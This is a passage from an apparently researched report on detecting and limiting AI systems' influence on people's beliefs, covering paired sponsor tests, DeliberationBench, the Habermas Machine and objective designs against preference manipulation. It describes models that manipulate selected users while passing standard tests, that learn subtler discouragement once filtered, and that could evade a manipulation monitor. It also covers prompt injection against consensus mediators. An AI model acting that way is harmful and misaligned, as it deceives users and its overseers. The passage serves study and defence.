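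A pattern can also be spread across many conversations. If the assistant mentions prestige in a third of its conversations with Dana, each remark may be a reasonable comment about a job. Only someone who read the whole year's transcripts would see how often it came up. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't find such patterns. They recommend that future work follow users across conversations and interview them. That would require much more access to people's private lives, so it would probably have to rely on volunteers.

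Detectors can also become less useful once developers train against them. In the booking experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, filtering out bad conversations led the model to replace lies with subtler discouragement. If the cue count falls after such training, the model may be manipulating people less, or it may be doing so in ways the judge doesn't recognise.

### Changing only the user or the sponsor

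A paired test can detect some of what a cue count misses. Researchers ask the system the same question twice, changing one thing the second time, and compare the answers. The difference between the answers is the evidence, so researchers don't need to decide whether either answer is manipulative on its own.

To test for a sponsor's influence, researchers could ask Dana's question once with a hidden instruction that the new employer pays the assistant's developer for each successful placement, and once without it. Everything else, including the facts about the job, would stay the same. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one pair of answers proves little, and the researchers would need many questions like Dana's.

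Suppose they ran 200 pairs and recorded whether each answer mentioned the distance from family. The following numbers are invented:

| | Sponsored answer mentions it | Sponsored answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsponsored answer mentions it** | 96 | 60 |
| **Unsponsored answer omits it** | 12 | 32 |

The unsponsored assistant mentions family in 78% of answers and the sponsored one in 54%. In 72 pairs, only one of the two answers mentions it, the unsponsored one in 60 pairs and the sponsored one in 12. If the sponsor made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance far less than once in a million times. The test can reveal this slant even if every sentence in all 400 answers is true and free of cues.

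Changing only the user works the same way. The model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained to exploit 2% of its users looked normal on standard tests, but giving it the same request with two different user backgrounds would probably have revealed the difference in its behavior. Yao, Parihar and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of sycophancy by varying who made a claim, but they were testing for deference rather than a hidden goal.

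Sabour and colleagues' experiment comes close to a sponsor test, because every version of GPT-4o dealt with the same questions and options and only its instructions differed. But each participant talked to only one version, and the conversations diverged. The results therefore show the average effect of a hidden goal on people's choices, but not what a neutral assistant would have said to the same person at the same point.

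When a system's answers vary by user, the difference is harder to interpret than when they vary by sponsor. An assistant should probably speak differently to someone who says she has just lost her father, and a good tutor gives beginners and experts different answers. It is hard to think of a similar reason for an adviser to leave out Dana's parents because the employer is paying.

Paired tests also miss some biases. If the developer's training has made the assistant favour paying employers regardless of its instructions, both answers will have the same slant and the comparison won't reveal it. Outside researchers can write a sponsor's instruction and see how a model responds to it, but they usually can't see the instructions a company has given the assistant Dana is using.

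## Comparing AI influence with well-run human deliberation

Paired tests compare a system with itself, so they can't reveal a slant that appears in both answers. Researchers need an outside standard to detect that kind of slant. One proposal is to take a process that most people accept as a fair way of changing minds, measure how it changes views on a set of questions, and check whether talking to an AI system changes them in a similar way.

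People who disagree about a policy can sometimes agree on how to discuss it. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax won't agree on which way a chatbot should move public opinion, but they may well agree that a balanced briefing and a discussion with people from both sides would be fair. Ammann also judges changes in values by the process behind them. Researchers can organise and measure a discussion among real people, unlike idealised reflection.

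### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. It is a survey of a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. Organisers have run more than 150 of them in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* A typical poll has five steps:

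1. The organisers ask a random sample of the public how strongly they support or oppose a set of proposals.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups with a moderator.
4. The groups put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with each other.
5. Participants answer the original questions again, anonymously.

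Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement, and the organisers discourage shows of hands, so participants have less reason to go along with a majority.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, argue that the resulting changes of opinion are plausibly legitimate. The method is nonpartisan, and participants hear facts and objections they would otherwise have missed. Those who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

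### Whether group discussion distorts opinion

That last claim is open to doubt, because people in groups also influence each other in ways that have little to do with reasons. Cass Sunstein found that discussion among like-minded people makes their opinions more extreme. People may also converge because disagreeing is uncomfortable, or defer to whoever speaks most confidently.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for these effects in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. For each combination, the researchers put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\bar{A}_1$ and $\bar{A}_2$ be the group's average opinion before and after the discussion, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard deviations. They then calculated

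$$H = s_1 - s_2, \qquad P = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1)\,S, \qquad D = (\bar{A}_2 - \bar{A}_1)\,R$$

$H$ measures homogenisation and is positive if opinions move closer together. $P$ measures polarisation, meaning movement of the group's average opinion towards the nearer end of the scale. $S$ is 1 if that average started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. $D$ measures domination, meaning movement towards the initial opinion of the group's more advantaged members, such as men or people with more education. $R$ is 1 if those members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it.

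Suppose a group's average rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while its standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.22, and its richer members started at 0.70. Then $H$ is 0.03, and $P$ and $D$ are both 0.05, so the group shows all three patterns. If social pressure were driving the changes, most groups should look like this one. They didn't:

| Pattern | Share of cases that showed it | Average size |
|---|---|---|
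| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination, by gender, education, income or all three | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Individuals' opinions moved by 0.203 on average, so the small numbers don't simply mean that everyone ignored the discussion. Advantaged members moved slightly further towards the others than the others moved towards them.

This is good evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely suffer from these three group effects, but weaker evidence that participants weighed reasons well. A slanted briefing that pushed everyone's opinion up by 0.1 would register as polarisation in groups that started above the midpoint and as the opposite in groups that started below it, and the two could cancel out over many issues. Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing and that nobody can do this neutrally.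 Fishkin is also one of the researchers behind the 21-poll study, so a similar analysis by people with no connection to the method would be useful.

The results probably don't carry over to group discussion in general. Luskin and colleagues expect more distortion where organisers ask for a consensus, call for public votes or recruit people who already agree. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation. Roughly half found that polarisation increased, and the rest found that it decreased.

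Goyal and colleagues also analysed discussions in 116 online groups of American students. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements for how far each supported the proposal and how well the speaker justified it. Opinions moved towards the side that the group's statements favoured, and moved further when the statements were better justified. The second result is consistent with reasons persuading people, but people who conform would also move towards whatever their group was saying, and a statement scored well on justification if it contained examples or anecdotes, which can be poor reasons.

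### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues used four of these polls as a standard for AI influence. The polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, had 2,460 participants in total. Their 65 proposals covered 12 topics and included ending greenhouse gas emissions from coal by 2035, giving every adult $1,000 a month, and letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them.

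The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the others talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. Unlike the models in most persuasion experiments, these had no instructions to argue for a side.

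The travel conversations were an important control because half the topics concerned chatbots. Ten minutes with a pleasant chatbot might change someone's opinion of what chatbots should be allowed to do, whatever the conversation was about.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about American politics and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Some of this movement occurs simply because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

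For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association. Among people who had talked about travel, the researchers found no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered. The positive association also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinions.

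The six models had very similar effects, although participants clearly preferred some to others and rated GPT-5 lowest on most measures. The similar effects could mean that all six give people much the same information, or that they share the same biases.

The results for the spread of opinion were less reassuring. The standard deviation fell by an average of 0.13 points in the original polls, but after the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not clearly change after the AI conversations (a rise of 0.03, p = 0.71).

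The rise in spread was statistically significant when the researchers compared people's answers before and after (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so it's uncertain whether discussing the topic with an AI caused the rise. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone would push supporters and opponents further apart, but they didn't test this.

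Part of the contrast may come from the polls. Goyal and colleagues examined the control groups of two large online polls, which answered the survey twice but did not deliberate. Their opinions moved closer together on nearly every question, and in the 2023 poll the variance (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by 5.8%. A standard deviation that started at 3 points would fall by about 0.09 points. Among people who did deliberate in the 2022 poll, the spread increased on 39% of the questions. Narrowing is therefore not a reliable sign of good deliberation, and a fairer test would compare both the polls and the AI conversations with their own control groups.

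### When the averages match

The case for using deliberative polls is based on their process, but the benchmark compares only their results. An AI system could produce similar results by a very different process. Suppose four residents rate a plan for a new tram line from 0 to 10. In a deliberative poll, they all learn that the line would cost less than they had thought. Assistant A gives each resident arguments for the view they already lean towards. Assistant B falsely tells Ana that the tram would stop outside her house, and falsely tells the others that it would double their fares.

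| | Before | After the poll | After assistant A | After assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Dev | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| **Average** | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Standard deviation** | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The average rises by one point in every case. Assistant A's results differ from the poll's in standard deviation, but assistant B's match the poll's on both measures, even though assistant B lied to all four people.

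Following individuals would expose the difference, and Goyal and colleagues propose a way to do this. They measure how far people keep their order, from the strongest opponent to the strongest supporter, with Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In the two large polls, deliberation reshuffled people more than repeating the survey did, on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Goyal and colleagues think this may indicate that participants really reconsidered their views. But in the tram example, $\tau$ is 1 after the honest poll and 0 after assistant B's lies, so the lies caused more reshuffling. Reshuffling shows that people changed their minds relative to each other, but not whether they had good reasons.

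A correlation across proposals also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. A system would correlate perfectly with the polls if it moved people three times as far in the same direction, or if it added an extra point of support to every proposal.

Hewitt and colleagues say that developers shouldn't train models to score well on the benchmark. In their plain-language account, Kroner Dale and colleagues say that a correlation near or below zero is a cause for concern, but that a correlation of one isn't the goal. A model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. It could also disagree with a poll because it had better information than the participants, and a different random sample of participants might have changed their minds differently.

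Training models to score well on the benchmark would make these problems worse. If developers rewarded a model for raising support for a proposal by half a point because a poll once had that effect, the model would have an influence incentive, and a high score would be little evidence of how it had persuaded people. Hewitt and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to find large differences that people should investigate, especially any that benefit the company behind the model. An example would be if talking to a company's chatbot made people more willing to let chatbots use their conversations without telling them, while the polls had moved opinion the other way.

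Nobody can run a deliberative poll on whether Dana should move, because the answer depends on her own values and parents, which a random sample of the public doesn't share. Researchers could compare her assistant's effect with that of a long talk with a careers adviser and a few friends who disagree, but few people would accept any one such group as the standard for everyone.

### The Habermas Machine

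AI systems can also take part in human deliberation. Deliberative polls are expensive and take up days of people's time, so few citizens join one. Software already does some of the moderating. In the online polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, an automated moderator queued speakers and gave each up to 45 seconds. Such a system affects who speaks and for how long, but it doesn't put anything into words for the group.

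The Habermas Machine does. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that decisions are legitimate when the people affected could reach them through free and equal discussion. Groups of up to five people in the UK used it to look for common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person writes a short opinion with reasons.
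2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what they wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election, and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. Participants rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.

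At the end, participants choose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes. Participants never talk to each other directly, which may make it easier to be candid but gives them little chance to build trust.

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the AI mediator helped people find common ground better than human mediators did, participants preferred the revised statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. The advantage over human mediators was modest. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, where 50% would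 mean no preference.

The criticisms are meant to let people who disagree with the first draft improve it, so giving the minority extra weight isn't necessarily a fault. But someone has to decide how much weight is fair, and here that decision depends partly on how the models respond to criticism.

The machine also selects statements that it predicts people will approve of. As with approval training, high approval doesn't prove that the group was well served. A vague statement can win wide support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. The statements in these experiments were informative, but the same method might produce blander ones for a group of a thousand people.

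A mediator that reads everyone's contributions is also open to attack. Gudiño and colleagues found that a participant could distort consensus statements by hiding instructions to the model in their own contribution (prompt injection). The off-the-shelf models they tested were most vulnerable when opinion was evenly divided, and defences helped only partly.

### Facilitators that steer, support or challenge

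A facilitator that joins a live discussion has more ways to influence it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people divide $7,200 of real money between charities. Participants worked in groups of three and had five minutes to discuss each decision. In the larger of two studies, groups had no facilitator, a facilitator that summarised the discussion, or one that followed principles for preventing common failures such as premature agreement.

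Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, however, participation was no more equal than before. The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions.

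The finding about money came from an exploratory analysis of nine charities, so chance may account for some of the larger shifts. Five-minute discussions are also very different from a deliberative poll. Even so, organisers who want to know whether a facilitator is steering a group need to check what the group decided, as well as how satisfied its members were.

A facilitator can look for common ground or raise objections that nobody in the group has mentioned. Xia, Wang and colleagues compared these approaches in discussions of Dutch climate policy in *Consensus or Diversity?*. One AI facilitator summarised the discussion and suggested compromises. Another used a national survey to identify a kind of person whose view was missing from the discussion, then presented that person's arguments with evidence.

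With the supportive facilitator, two of four groups moved further in the direction they were already leaning. With the challenging one, most groups became more moderate, and participants said they had learned more. This fits the idea that like-minded groups polarise because they hear too many arguments for one side. But the experiment had only 16 participants, all students on the same course, and the researchers call their findings descriptive. Becoming more moderate also isn't always an improvement, since a group's original view is sometimes right.

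More information doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with 414 people, groups had to choose the best candidate from information scattered among their members. Facilitating the group as a whole was best at bringing out the facts in favour of the right candidate, but facilitating members individually was better at getting groups to choose that candidate from the more limited facts they had.

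### Whether an AI can be a deliberating partner

Some people think that AI systems have no place in deliberation except as tools, and that a person who talks to a chatbot is at best thinking alone with help. In the tradition that Habermas founded, a fair decision comes from a dialogue among those it affects. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, a paper about medical decisions, says that those affected are entitled to present their own interests. On this view, an AI system isn't one of them, because it doesn't pay the tax or live beside the tram line being debated. It also can't take responsibility for what it says, and it can produce an argument for any position on request.

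One reply is that something can contribute usefully to deliberation without being a partner in it. The briefing papers and the moderator in a deliberative poll have no vote and no stake in the result. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested wording to one person in a divisive political conversation, who could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their own policy positions didn't change. An assistant like this can help two people talk without joining the argument, although the experiments on co-writing show that suggested wording can also carry a bias.

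The reply is much weaker when the AI deliberates in someone's place. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for people, because even with a good mediator, participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would save a lot of time, but a representative can change its position even though the person it represents has heard none of the reasons.

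AI representatives may also lack the variety of the people they replace. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The AI groups scored 2.94 on an automatic measure of discussion quality, close to the 2.98 for human groups, but their diversity of perspectives was only 6.5, compared with 18.8 for humans. Views also moved closer together during the human discussions and further apart during the AI ones. Someone who read only the transcripts could easily think that the AI groups had considered the question as thoroughly as people would.

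Dana could ask her assistant to argue her parents' side, and it might raise things she hadn't thought of, but it would be guessing what they would say. Her parents might tell her that they had been hoping she would go, or that one of them was ill, and the assistant would not have read either fact anywhere.

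## Limiting influence through the system's objective

Cue counts, paired tests and benchmarks are methods for detecting influence that a system has already learned to exert. Developers can also change the objective, the quantity that training maximizes, to try to keep a system from learning such influence. In the five-day news feed, alarming the reader earned more points than showing calm news (44 to 30) only because the changed reader gave higher scores. Calm news would win if the objective ignored those extra points or subtracted a penalty for them.

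### Looking only one day ahead

The simplest change is a shorter horizon. The system counts only the reward from its next step and picks the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

For the feed, this means showing whatever the reader would score highest with the preferences they have today. Calm news scores higher on the first day, 6 to 4, and doesn't change the reader's preferences, so the feed shows it all week.

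This works only because alarming news starts out less popular. If the reader initially valued it at 7, a feed with a one-day horizon would show it immediately. The feed would also show only alarming news to a reader whose preferences another app had already changed.

Some researchers recommend short planning horizons to prevent manipulation, while YouTube explored longer ones partly to avoid clickbait. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues explain the conflict by separating three effects. A short horizon puts some influence out of reach, because a system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a tactic that takes ten. It can also remove the incentive to influence users, as in the feed. But it leaves out later harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes.

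One product can have several of these problems at once. A horizon long enough to remove the reward for clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to addict users. Short horizons also make systems less useful. A maths tutor rewarded only for a student's score today would have no incentive to set a dull exercise that improves the score next week.

### Scoring by the preferences someone started with

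The feed could instead plan the whole week but score every day with the reader's first-day preferences, $\theta_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Always showing calm stories scores 30, and always showing alarming ones scores 20. Each alarming story lowers the score by 2 points no matter when it appears, so the feed never shows one. A developer might do something similar by learning a model of a user's preferences once, freezing it and using it to train the system.

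Freezing preserves whatever preferences the reader has at the start. For a reader who has already been changed, alarming news scores 50 and calm news scores 10. If that reader regained a taste for calm news, the best plan under this objective would be to make them prefer alarming news again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and note that retraining the model from time to time may not help, because a locked-in person may ask for more of the same. In the music version of the example, the listener would hear familiar songs forever.

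This objective can also drive people away from the preferences it serves. The best plan according to the starting preferences of Derek, the would-be poet, is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then give every day a score of −10.

### Charging for a shift

A third approach keeps the reader's daily scores but subtracts a penalty $p$ for each day the feed serves someone whose preferences it has shifted. The feed could also wait before alarming the reader, so the penalty has to outweigh the gain from those plans too. In each row of the table, the feed shows calm news until the day given and alarming news from then on.

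| First alarming story | Score before penalty | Days with shifted preferences | Always calm (30) wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 44 | 4 | $p$ is above 3.5 |
| Day 2 | 40 | 3 | $p$ is above 3.33 |
| Day 3 | 36 | 2 | $p$ is above 3 |
| Day 4 | 32 | 1 | $p$ is above 2 |
| Day 5 | 28 | 0 | always |

Any penalty above 3.5 therefore keeps the feed calm. Over $H$ days the threshold is $4 - 2/(H-1)$, so a penalty of 4 is enough however long the feed runs.

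The reader's scores don't determine $p$, so someone has to choose it. The original reader might ask for a penalty of 10 and the changed reader for none. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar contest in which each version of a person exaggerates its scores to outweigh the other's, and the numbers grow without limit. The same penalty would also stop the listener from discovering demanding music.

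Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed a more refined penalty. They first define "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural shift. The system then earns more if the items people choose would also have appealed to them with these safer preferences. At each step it collects

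$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1 V(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2 V(x_t, u'_t)\right]$$

Here $V(x_t, u)$ is the value of the chosen item $x_t$ to someone with preferences $u$. The person's actual preferences are $u_t$, their initial preferences are $u_0$, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations are $u'_t$. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the safer preferences count.

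In the feed example, with initial preferences as the only check, always showing calm news scores $30 + 30\nu_1$ and always showing alarming news scores $44 + 20\nu_1$. Calm news scores higher only if $\nu_1$ is above 1.4, so with a weight of 1, alarming news still wins by 64 to 60. Adding the natural shift as a second check with the same weight widens that lead to about 102 to 78, because most readers would come to prefer alarming news even with a random feed. Such a feed would show half of all readers an alarming story on the first day, and 15 out of 16 would have changed by the fifth.

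The method did better in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where users drifted towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The table shows the total value of the chosen items over ten steps, measured against each of three sets of preferences. The penalised system gave the three sets equal weight.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
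| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The penalised recommender kept users much closer to both sets of safer preferences. It also lost about 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so its high sum shows that the training worked but doesn't show that real users would have been better off.

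### Giving no credit for reward gained by changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the premise that it is hard to say which preferences are good. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs are. They train the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, rather than rewarding it for the right ones.

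In their causal diagrams, an action can raise the reward directly or by first changing the person. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the person. To score a possible action $a$, the designers:

1. choose a default action $\bar a$;
2. work out how the person's preferences $Z$ would develop after the default;
3. calculate the total reward from $a$ as if the person had those preferences.

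In symbols, the score is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the system will follow later and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the preferences that would follow from the default.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points and the long path earns 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective has to score each plan as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it will take the short path.

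If calm news is the default, the calculation keeps the reader's preferences as they were on day one. Showing alarming news every day then scores 20 and showing calm news every day scores 30, so the feed stays calm. If alarming news is the default, the calculation treats the reader as changed by day two, whatever the feed shows. The best plan is calm news on day one and alarming news afterwards, with a calculated score of 6 + 40 = 46. In practice, the reader is still unchanged until the alarming story on day two changes them, and the plan actually scores 40.

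A feed that made a new plan each morning from the reader's actual preferences would avoid this. It would show calm news every day, each time postponing the alarming stories to the next day. It would behave exactly like a feed with a one-day horizon, because in this example today's story affects later scores only by changing the reader. The two differ in settings where today's choice affects later scores in other ways. For example, a path-specific recommender can still plan to earn users' loyalty through good service, but a recommender with a one-day horizon would not consider future loyalty.

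### Influence without an incentive

A system with no incentive to change people may still change them. If the reader initially values alarming news at 7 instead of 4, the path-specific score favours always showing alarming news by 35 to 30, even with calm news as the default. The feed gets no credit for changing the reader, but it still changes them as a side effect of giving them what they like.

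Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. An ordinary system gradually encouraged predictable users to stay and made their tastes more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

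An earlier method repeatedly moved recommenders between groups of users so that they gained less from changing any one group. It looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it caused more drift once its recommendations became more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider removing the incentive safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already live with influences pulling in many directions. But they say this stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them. That seems quite likely on a platform with a lot of content. They regard proving stability as an open problem.

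A penalty does act on side effects, because it applies to the shift whatever caused it. But it can miss a shift that comes late. If alarming news scores 7, four calm days followed by an alarming fifth score 31. This beats the 30 for five calm days whatever the value of $p$, because the first day with shifted preferences comes after the week being scored. Designers could close this gap by also applying a penalty to the preferences the reader has at the end of the week.

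Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive more broadly than Farquhar and colleagues do in their diagrams, because they include side effects. If a feed were rewarded only for being random, changing its readers would not increase its reward, but the feed that scored best would still soon change nearly all of them. The broader definition counts this as an incentive. It is more useful for predicting whether a system will change people, while the narrower one is more useful for finding out why.

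### Eight objectives, two defaults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores count. The table applies them to the original feed, in which alarming news starts at 4. The last two columns show what the feed would do if the default (what the reader would see if the system did nothing) were calm news or alarming news.

| Objective | Preferences that score each day | Calm default | Alarming default |
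|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the reader has that day | Always alarming | Always alarming |
| Final reward | Those the reader ends with | Always alarming | Always alarming |
| Initial reward | Those the reader started with | Always calm | Always calm |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the reader would have had under the default | Always calm | Calm once, then alarming |
| Constrained real-time reward | That day's, but preferences must develop as under the default | Always calm | Always alarming |
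| Myopic reward | That day's, looking one day ahead | Always calm | Always calm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the reader could come to have | Always calm | Always alarming |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to change people. Even when planning for a single day, a system with this objective would favour alarming news, because the story would change the reader, who would then score it at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after it has affected them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

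ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every set of preferences the person could come to have scores it at least as well as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total score according to preferences $\theta$. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one set of preferences without becoming worse for another.

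The default matters most for the objectives designed to be careful. If the default feed is alarming, the constraint on real-time reward requires the system to alarm the reader on day one, because their preferences would have developed that way anyway. ParetoUD also keeps the alarming feed, because the changed reader would be worse off under any other plan. Both objectives protect people from the system but not from whatever the designers chose as inaction. For a platform that has run an engagement-driven feed for ten years, "no change from the present" could be a poor default.

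Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The news and music examples support a version of this conclusion. Their numbers are identical, so any objective based on those numbers treats them the same way. Anyone who thinks that only the listener should change will therefore find every row of the table wrong in one of the two examples, and a ninth objective based on the same numbers would also be wrong in one of them.

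This rules out a single formula for every purpose, but each product could still have a suitable one. A news service could use initial reward, and a music service could use real-time reward. The argument is more serious for a general-purpose assistant, which might discuss news, music and Dana's career in the same afternoon.

Carroll and colleagues' other evidence is five toy examples, including Derek's and one about a fitness app that nudges a tired woman to exercise. In their judgement, which they invite readers to dispute, six of the objectives recommend something undesirable in at least one example. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never do, but they mostly recommend doing nothing.

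Calling ParetoUD "impractically cautious" may be too strong. If the listener had valued demanding music at 7 from the start, both the original and the changed listener would prefer it, by 35 to 30 and by 50 to 10, and the system would play it. ParetoUD therefore allows influence that a person would welcome both before and after, which may include much of teaching. But it gets more cautious as the system gets more powerful, because an action must be acceptable under every set of preferences the system could produce. If an assistant were able to make Dana resent all career advice, that possibility alone could stop it from giving her any.

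ParetoUD's guarantee also depends on the scores. If clicks are the score, and people click on alarming stories both before and after their preferences change, the objective permits showing them alarming news even if it makes them miserable.

### Measuring the preferences

Carroll and colleagues assume in their comparison that the system knows what a person prefers and how those preferences would change. In practice, developers have to estimate both. The researchers tested estimation in the 2022 simulation by training a model on simulated users' past choices and using it in place of the true preferences. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated a sum of 7.2 for an unpenalised system trained with its help, when the true sum was 3.4. It also needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be hard to get right for real people.

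Path-specific scores are even harder to estimate because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments can't identify them beyond a single step. To compare always showing alarming news with always showing calm news, researchers would need to show a week of alarming news to someone who still had the preferences that a week of calm news would have produced. No such person exists, so the score has to come from a simulation or further assumptions.

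Asking people directly creates other difficulties. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that expressed preferences vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Preferences can also reverse simply because a choice gets closer, as when someone who planned to wait for a larger reward takes the smaller one at the last moment. A monitor could mistake either effect for influence by the system.

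How researchers word a question can also affect what a system learns from the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers reworded the questions people answered when comparing two behaviours, so that the answers would better fit the mathematical model used to interpret them. One rewording improved the reward that the system learned, while another gave no consistent improvement. Reward models, which predict the answer people would prefer, can also be sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines cases in which their predictions reverse when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

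Even modest monitoring errors could make a penalty ineffective. In the original feed, a penalty of 4 per shifted day keeps the news calm. If the monitor misses a fifth of those days, the average penalty falls to 3.2, and the feed again scores higher by always showing alarming news (31.2) than by staying calm (30). Training would also favour whichever shifts the monitor misses most. For example, if developers measured Dana's values with a monthly questionnaire, her assistant could avoid the penalty by making her care more about status while teaching her to describe it as wanting interesting work.

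## Limiting influence during a conversation

Developers can also limit influence by changing the conversation itself. They can instruct a model to make only accurate claims, tell users what the model is trying to do, or have a second system monitor for manipulation. Researchers usually test these safeguards by measuring how much less people change their minds than they do without them.

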